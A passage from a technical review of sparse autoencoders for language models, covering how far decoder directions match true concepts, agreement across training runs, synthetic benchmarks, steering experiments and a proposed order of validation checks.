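For real language models, Chen and colleagues divide the latents into groups with different target firing rates. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, these SAEs, with about 66,000 latents, had similar error to TopK SAEs at the same sparsity, and their directions agreed better across three random seeds. SAEs with a penalty on the size of the code did even better in three of four comparisons. The comparisons covered only the top 0.3% or 0.05% of latents, ranked either by maximum activity or by how far that maximum stood out from the latent's usual activity. The top 0.05% is only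 about 33 latents, so the results are weak evidence about a typical latent.

### Agreement between SAEs and agreement with the network

Two SAEs can satisfy all of Nelson and colleagues' conditions and learn the same directions, even though those directions don't match the concepts. In the pets example, every text is about either dogs or cats. If the overall strength varies from text to text, two SAEs with two latents each and one active latent per text can reconstruct everything exactly, but only by pointing one latent at the dog texts and the other at the cat texts. Two dog texts then share exactly one active latent, as the crossing condition requires, and the directions satisfy isometry with $\delta = 0.5$. Both SAEs therefore learn the same "dog" latent, which is 45° away from the dog concept.

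Under stronger assumptions, the theorem could also limit the direction error, which is the distance between a latent's decoder direction and the true direction of its concept. Its proof does not depend on how anyone found the two decompositions, so the network's true concepts could replace the second SAE. The bound above would then apply to the distance between $u_k$ and $w_i$. This would require exactly as many concepts as latents, with exactly $k$ concepts present on every input, and the concepts would have to satisfy the conditions on isometry, crossing and variation. The pets example does not meet these requirements because each text contains two concepts and the SAE uses one latent. Nelson and colleagues do not claim to recover the true concepts, since nobody can check these assumptions without knowing those concepts.

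Disagreement between SAEs is easier to interpret. Matched latents in the plain TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M have an average cosine similarity of about 0.81, which corresponds to an angle of about 36° between their decoder directions. If both latents in a typical pair represent the same concept, at least one must be about 18° or more away from that concept's direction. They could instead represent different concepts if there are more concepts than latents and each SAE learns a different selection of them.

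## Testing decoder directions as concept directions

Nobody can measure a latent's direction error in a real language model, because the concept's true direction is unknown. Researchers have to test the direction indirectly. They can retrain the SAE and see whether the direction changes, build artificial data from directions they chose, or push an activation along the direction and see how the model's output changes.

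### What two training runs imply about direction error

Suppose two SAEs each have a latent for the same concept, with decoder directions $u$ and $u'$, and let $w$ be the concept's own direction. If both latents have a direction error of at most $\nu$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|u - u'\| \;\le\; \|u - w\| + \|w - u'\| \;\le\; 2\nu$$

Nelson and colleagues do not give this bound, but it applies to their measurements. Two vectors of length 1 are $\sqrt{2 - 2\,u \cdot u'}$ apart, so any cosine between two runs implies a minimum error for the worse of the two directions:

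| Cosine between the two runs | Distance between them | Minimum error of the worse direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| 0.45 | 1.05 | 0.52 |

If a pair matches the average of 0.81 for the TopK latents on Pythia-160M, its minimum error is 0.31, which corresponds to the angle of about 18° given earlier.

More runs make the bound stricter. If nine directions have a cosine of 0.81 with each other, their average has a length of 0.91. Any unit vector, including $w$, then has an average cosine of at most 0.91 with the nine, so at least one of them is 0.42 or more away from $w$.

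The bound can reveal error but can't rule it out, because two runs can agree perfectly and both be wrong, as with the "dog" latent in the pets example. It also assumes that the two latents stand for the same concept, which a matching procedure can't guarantee.

### Latents that other runs do not find

An average cosine of 0.81 could mean that most pairs are moderately close, or that most are nearly identical and a few are unrelated. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports a result closer to the second pattern. The paper compares two SAEs with about 33,000 latents, trained on a middle layer of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

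They then paired each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other to maximize the average cosine, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They called a latent shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. The cosines formed two groups, one from close matches and one from "orphan" latents whose partners were largely unrelated to them. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the shared fraction was 30%.

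A cosine of 0.7 still allows an error of 0.39 in one of the two directions, so even 42% may overestimate the share of directions that are accurate. But an orphan's direction can still be accurate. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its partner responded to characters inside longer words, often in other languages. These are plainly different concepts, so the bound does not limit the error in either direction. The pair is better evidence that the second SAE had no separate latent for the first concept.

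A pair of features that responded to percent signs is more informative about direction. Their descriptions were nearly the same and both predicted activity very well, but the features' alignment was only 0.75. If the cosine between their decoder directions was also about 0.75, at least one of those directions was at a distance of 0.35 or more from the concept direction.

After nine training runs, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one SAE. This share fell as more SAEs were trained, but a curve that levelled off above zero fitted the decline better than one that reached zero. Fewer latents matched across SAEs, as a proportion, when the SAEs were wider or had more active latents, and longer training increased the proportion. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, which fits the earlier finding that adding a penalty to TopK made the most influential latents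 more reproducible.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in another run. Stable latents made most of the contribution to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Unstable latents had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Across runs, however, the unstable latents lay in the same low-dimensional subspaces.

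For example, if a concept occupies a plane, one run might cover it with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. The closest directions from different runs then have a cosine of only 0.5, although both runs represent the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data, where SAEs recovered the subspace but not the individual directions. Direction error isn't well defined for such a latent, because the concept has no single direction. The whole subspace is a better choice for measuring or removing the concept.

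### More training data

Part of the disagreement could come from too little training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations each with one trained on 500 million, holding the number of training steps and the other settings fixed. The table gives the results for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. "Same partner" means that the encoder and decoder pairings gave the same latent, and "shared" also requires both cosines to reach 0.7.

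| SAE | Activations | Same partner | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Reconstruction was already close to the 500-million reference at 5 million activations and very close at 25 million, but the decoder directions were not. At 5 million, matched BatchTopK latents had an average decoder cosine of 0.454. Scores based on automated descriptions did not improve consistently with more data, so a user could not have used either measure to tell when the directions had settled.

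The examples suggest caution about the "same partner" figures, because both pairings can pick the same partner for a latent even when the two latents clearly stand for different concepts. In one such ReLU pair, with medium alignment, the latent from the smaller data set responded to words about cancer and medical research, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

The two SAEs may also have started from the same random weights. Two of the three published example pairs have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different. If they did start from the same weights, some of the agreement comes from that, and SAEs with different starting weights might agree less. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about the public Gemma Scope SAEs, which all used the same random seed.

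More data should help only if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique. Under those conditions, Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on a fixed fraction of the data and on all of it converge to the same directions as the data grow. Neither condition is safe to assume. For instance, if every dog is a pet, even infinite text would not determine the dog direction.

### Artificial data with known directions

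With artificial data, researchers can compute the direction error directly because they know the true directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on data built from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. The SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct L0. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (a type that learns nested dictionaries of increasing size) explained between 67% and 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data.

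Scores on this kind of test need a baseline, because the study compares each true direction with the nearest decoder direction, and some decoder direction will be fairly near by chance. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the nearest typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with a given true direction, so a score of 0.35 would be no better than an untrained dictionary's. With 16,384 latents in 2,304 dimensions, the corresponding cosine is only about 0.08.

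This was an unusually hard test. With 20 active concepts of equal strength in 100 dimensions, the typical interference in a linear reading is $\sqrt{20/100}$, or about 0.45, compared with 0.09 for 20 concepts in Gemma-2-2B. SAEs on language models may therefore still find some correct directions. But TopK succeeded in one setting, so the task was not impossible, and the other results are clear evidence that an SAE can explain 70% of the variance with a dictionary that is almost entirely wrong.

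Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger benchmark meant to resemble a language model more closely. It has 16,384 random directions, and its concepts are correlated and form hierarchies. SAEs trained on it showed several problems also seen in SAEs trained on language models, including good reconstruction with poor latents. This makes it more plausible that findings from the artificial data also apply to language models.

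Matching Pursuit SAEs failed in a new way. Their encoders choose latents one at a time, each based on the part of the activation that is still unexplained. These SAEs used superposition noise to lower their reconstruction error without learning the true directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that more expressive encoders can easily overfit in this way. Such overfitting could also explain why Nelson and colleagues' multistep encoder had the lowest error on real activations but the least reproducible directions.

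*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same artificial data to check popular quality scores against the truth. It keeps two measures apart:

- The direction score pairs decoder directions with true directions one to one and averages the absolute cosines.
- The firing score pairs each latent with the concept it correlates with best and computes F1.

The "dog" latent in the pets example would score 1 for firing but only 0.71 for direction. If a quality score rises and falls with the direction score across many artificial SAEs, we have some reason to trust that quality score on real models. However, every concept in these data has exactly one direction, and whether that is true in a real model is part of what a user would like to establish.

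### Why firing patterns do not determine effects

Many users care less about the exact angle than about what happens when they steer with a latent. They usually choose one that fires when the model shows the behaviour they want to change. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such activation evidence generally cannot determine the effect of an intervention.

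In the simplest example, an activation has two entries that are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A regression of the output on the first entry has a slope of 1, so the first entry looks important, but changing it alone has no effect on the output. More natural inputs would not help, because the two entries never differ on them and steering produces an activation that no natural input produces.

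A model's gradient contains the missing information, because it gives the rate at which the output changes with each entry of the activation. A single backward pass computes the gradient for a given prompt. Guo and colleagues compared predictions from gradients with predictions from regression slopes for four pairs of models and SAEs, on tasks such as naming the language of a country.

For latents selected by an activity-based method, the median effect predicted by the gradient was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the regression slope. In a separate test with small steering steps, the gradient closely matched the actual effects. It also correctly predicted the direction of change in 91–97% of single-latent ablations that had any effect, compared with 17–35% for the regression.

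The regression scored below chance partly because Guo and colleagues counted predictions of no change as wrong. The regression used only the final token, where many latents never fired, so it predicted no change for them. Missing these effects is a real weakness, but it is different from getting their sign wrong. Gradient predictions were also far off for most latents when the steering step was five times the latent's largest observed activity.

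Ranking latents by activity can be misleading. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed this probability, but ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. In every combination of model and task, however, sets of latents chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation.

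The gradient finds latents that change a particular answer. The latent that changes it the most may mix the right concept with two others, so a large effect is not enough to establish that a latent's direction is correct.

### Steering at several strengths

Steering tests usually use one latent at one strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) varied the strength, steered with several latents together, and added random directions for comparison. Most of their detailed results are for Qwen3-1.7B, where the average activation at the layer they steered had a length of 1,577.

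One latent fired most strongly on text in which the model said it was an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Adding 1,000 along the latent's decoder direction removed all of these disclaimers rather than producing more. At 500, the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. On Gemma-2-2B, subtracting 200 along a similar latent's direction replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we", and the text stayed coherent.

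The label correctly described when the latent fired but did not predict the effect of adding its direction. This does not prove that the direction was wrong, because an addition of 1,000 is large compared with an activation of length 1,577, and a nonlinear model may respond strangely to a change that large even along the true direction. A search through the 50 top-ranked latents on Qwen found no other coherent switch of this kind, because the text had already begun to break down at the strengths where the style changed.

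Another experiment used three latents that all seemed to steer towards philosophical content. Their decoder directions were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24. Suppressing any one of them left unrelated tasks intact, but suppressing all three turned recipes and tyre-changing instructions into grammatical text filled with placeholder words. Testing the latents one at a time would have missed this effect, presumably because the other two compensated for the suppressed one.

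The damage depended on the direction of the change, not only its size. Random directions that distorted the activation by the same amount produced placeholder text in 6 of 2,400 answers, compared with 7 of 72 for the three latents together. The second count is small, but the confidence intervals do not overlap. Random directions still reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third. The usual automatic checks for broken text, which look for loops and abnormal lengths, sometimes found no problems in text with only a third of the normal variety.

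### Predicting side effects

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) asked whether a user could predict which latents would cause side effects before steering with them. Duan measured two properties, stability and collateral, for 300 latents in each of four models. Stability is high if adding the latent's direction changes the output in a similar way in different contexts. Collateral is the number of latents in a later layer whose activity changes noticeably when the direction is added.

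Decoder geometry predicted side effects in only some models. In GPT-2, latents with close neighbours among the decoder directions tended to have more side effects, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Pythia-70M, the correlation for a prediction based on geometry alone was only 0.09. In both Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B, the best single predictor of side effects was the size of the latent's direct effect on the output scores.

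Choosing latents by their predicted side effects brought modest gains on new texts. In Llama, the latents that Duan predicted to be clean had about a quarter less collateral for an effect of the same size than those predicted to be messy. The two groups had nearly the same stability, 0.22 and 0.21 on a scale where 1 means the same change in every context. Even the better latents' effects therefore depended heavily on the surrounding text. In GPT-2, the stability values were 0.61 and 0.54.

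Small interventions may also partly explain why Gemma had the weakest results in Duan's study. Duan added each decoder vector once, which is a tiny step in a model like Gemma-2-2B, where Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an average activation length of 772 at one layer. Tests with such small steps also provide little evidence about what happens at the strengths people use to change a model's writing.

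### Interpretability scores and steering

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs whose latents have better descriptions are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs of five types on three language models. They used a language model to judge how well descriptions predicted the latents' activity, and the AxBench benchmark to measure steering.

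AxBench adds a latent's direction to the model's activations while the model responds to ordinary instructions. A judge then gives the text 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes it zero.

The two rankings of SAEs had a Kendall correlation of 0.30, so for two SAEs picked at random, the one with better descriptions also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among sparse SAEs with an L0 of about 50, but there was no positive trend at an L0 of 520 or 820.

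Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. Each SAE's percentage improvement had almost no correlation with its interpretability (−0.07). They conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the best steering latents. That may be too strong, because they used percentage improvement instead of the final score, and an SAE that already steered well had less room to improve.

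The gap between how well latents detect a concept and how well they steer it can be even larger in image generators. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, tried to stop a model from drawing objects such as horses. The latents reliably located the horses, but pushing activations against the latents' directions produced activations unlike any the model normally has and caused severe artefacts in the pictures. Weaker pushes failed to remove the horse.

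Cassano and colleagues got better results by using the latents only as detectors. They replaced the activations where a latent detected a horse with activations from elsewhere in the same picture. Steering along a decoder direction may fail because the step is too large or because the direction is wrong, and this experiment doesn't distinguish the two. But removing an object may not require the decoder direction.

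### When SAE steering works well

Against these results stands the more favourable finding by Jørgensen and Hansen that SAE steering can come close to fine-tuning. The original AxBench study had found that SAEs steered much worse than simple baselines. Both studies used the same scoring, but they differed in how they chose and used the latents:

| | Original AxBench comparison | Jørgensen and Hansen |
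|---|---|---|
| Labels | written by a language model | tags that people gave to their own posts |
| Latents tested | those with existing public labels | the 50 best matches between latent and tag, after filtering |
| Steering strength | one setting for all latents | tuned separately for each latent |
| SAEs | less sparse | L0 of about 10 |

Sparsity does not seem to explain the difference, because less sparse SAEs worked about as well in Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison. Better labels explain only part of it. The choice of latents also mattered, since the latents their method chose steered better than random ones when both groups kept their original labels. Jørgensen and Hansen filtered out latents with little direct effect on the output, but skipping this step made only a modest difference.

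This last finding is compatible with the result that activity cannot determine effects, because the proof by Guo and colleagues allows activity and effects to coincide. The difference between the two studies' tests is a plausible reason why they coincide in this case. Jørgensen and Hansen looked for latents that fire throughout posts on a broad topic, such as baseball, and tested whether the model then mentioned baseball. Guo and colleagues measured the probability of one specific answer, which depends on many latents that all fire on similar prompts.

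The favourable result shows that an SAE contains some latents that steer well, but we can't infer from it how a typical latent behaves, because the method kept 50 matches from 131,000 latents. AxBench is also a lenient test of direction, since a direction 45° away from the concept could pass. For example, steering with the "dog" latent from the pets example would add equal amounts of "dog" and "pet", and the resulting text about a pet dog would get full marks for including dogs.

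### An order for the checks

A failed steering test is hard to interpret if the latent never matched the concept. It makes sense to start with the latent's activity, which is easy to check, and to leave steering until last.

1. **Correspondence.** Collect texts with and without the concept, including texts that mention it in unusual ways, and see whether one latent fires on nearly all of those that contain it. If it misses a recognisable group, such as every text about dogs, a more specific latent has probably absorbed part of the concept. If several latents each cover a share, the SAE has split it. Then look for a counterpart in an SAE trained from different starting weights. If there is none, the latent may be an accident of one training run or one choice among many within a larger subspace.
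2. **Cross-talk.** Test the latent on related concepts and on anything else that might differ between the two sets of texts, such as length. A latent for safe answers that also fires on all short answers fails here. So does a latent for mathematical transforms that fires on the Transformers films. Strongest activations alone can hide this, so the test should include texts on which the latent is only weakly active.
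3. **Overlap.** Compute the cosines between the latent's decoder direction and those of latents that fire on the same texts. A large cosine may be a sign of absorption or of real similarity between the concepts, and steering will spill over in either case. If a second SAE has a latent for the same concept, the distance between the two directions gives a minimum for the direction error.
4. **Error.** Measure the activation error on texts that contain the concept, because a rare concept hardly affects the average. If one direction dominates the variance, leave it out of the calculation. Then train a simple classifier to detect the concept from the error alone. If it succeeds, the SAE has left part of the concept out of its reconstruction, and removing the latent will not remove the concept.
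5. **Causal effect.** Steer in both directions and at several strengths, and compare the results with those of random directions that distort the activation equally. Check unrelated tasks too, both for this latent and for groups of latents with similar labels. A latent fails if amplifying it makes the labelled behaviour disappear, or if a random direction has the same effect. If the behaviour changes only when the text falls apart, the test says little about the concept.

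The "dog" latent in the pets example would pass most of these checks if every text about pets concerned either dogs or cats. The only sign of a problem would be its cosine of 0.5 with the "cat" latent.

Comparing the dog texts with a few texts about pets in general would reveal the problem. The general pet texts have activation (1, 0, 0) and the dog texts have (1, 1, 0), so subtracting the first from the second gives the dog concept's own direction, (0, 1, 0), which can be compared with the latent's direction. The subtraction would be less exact for a language model because real texts rarely differ in just one concept, but averaging the differences over many closely matched pairs of texts gives an estimate of the direction that does not depend on the SAE.
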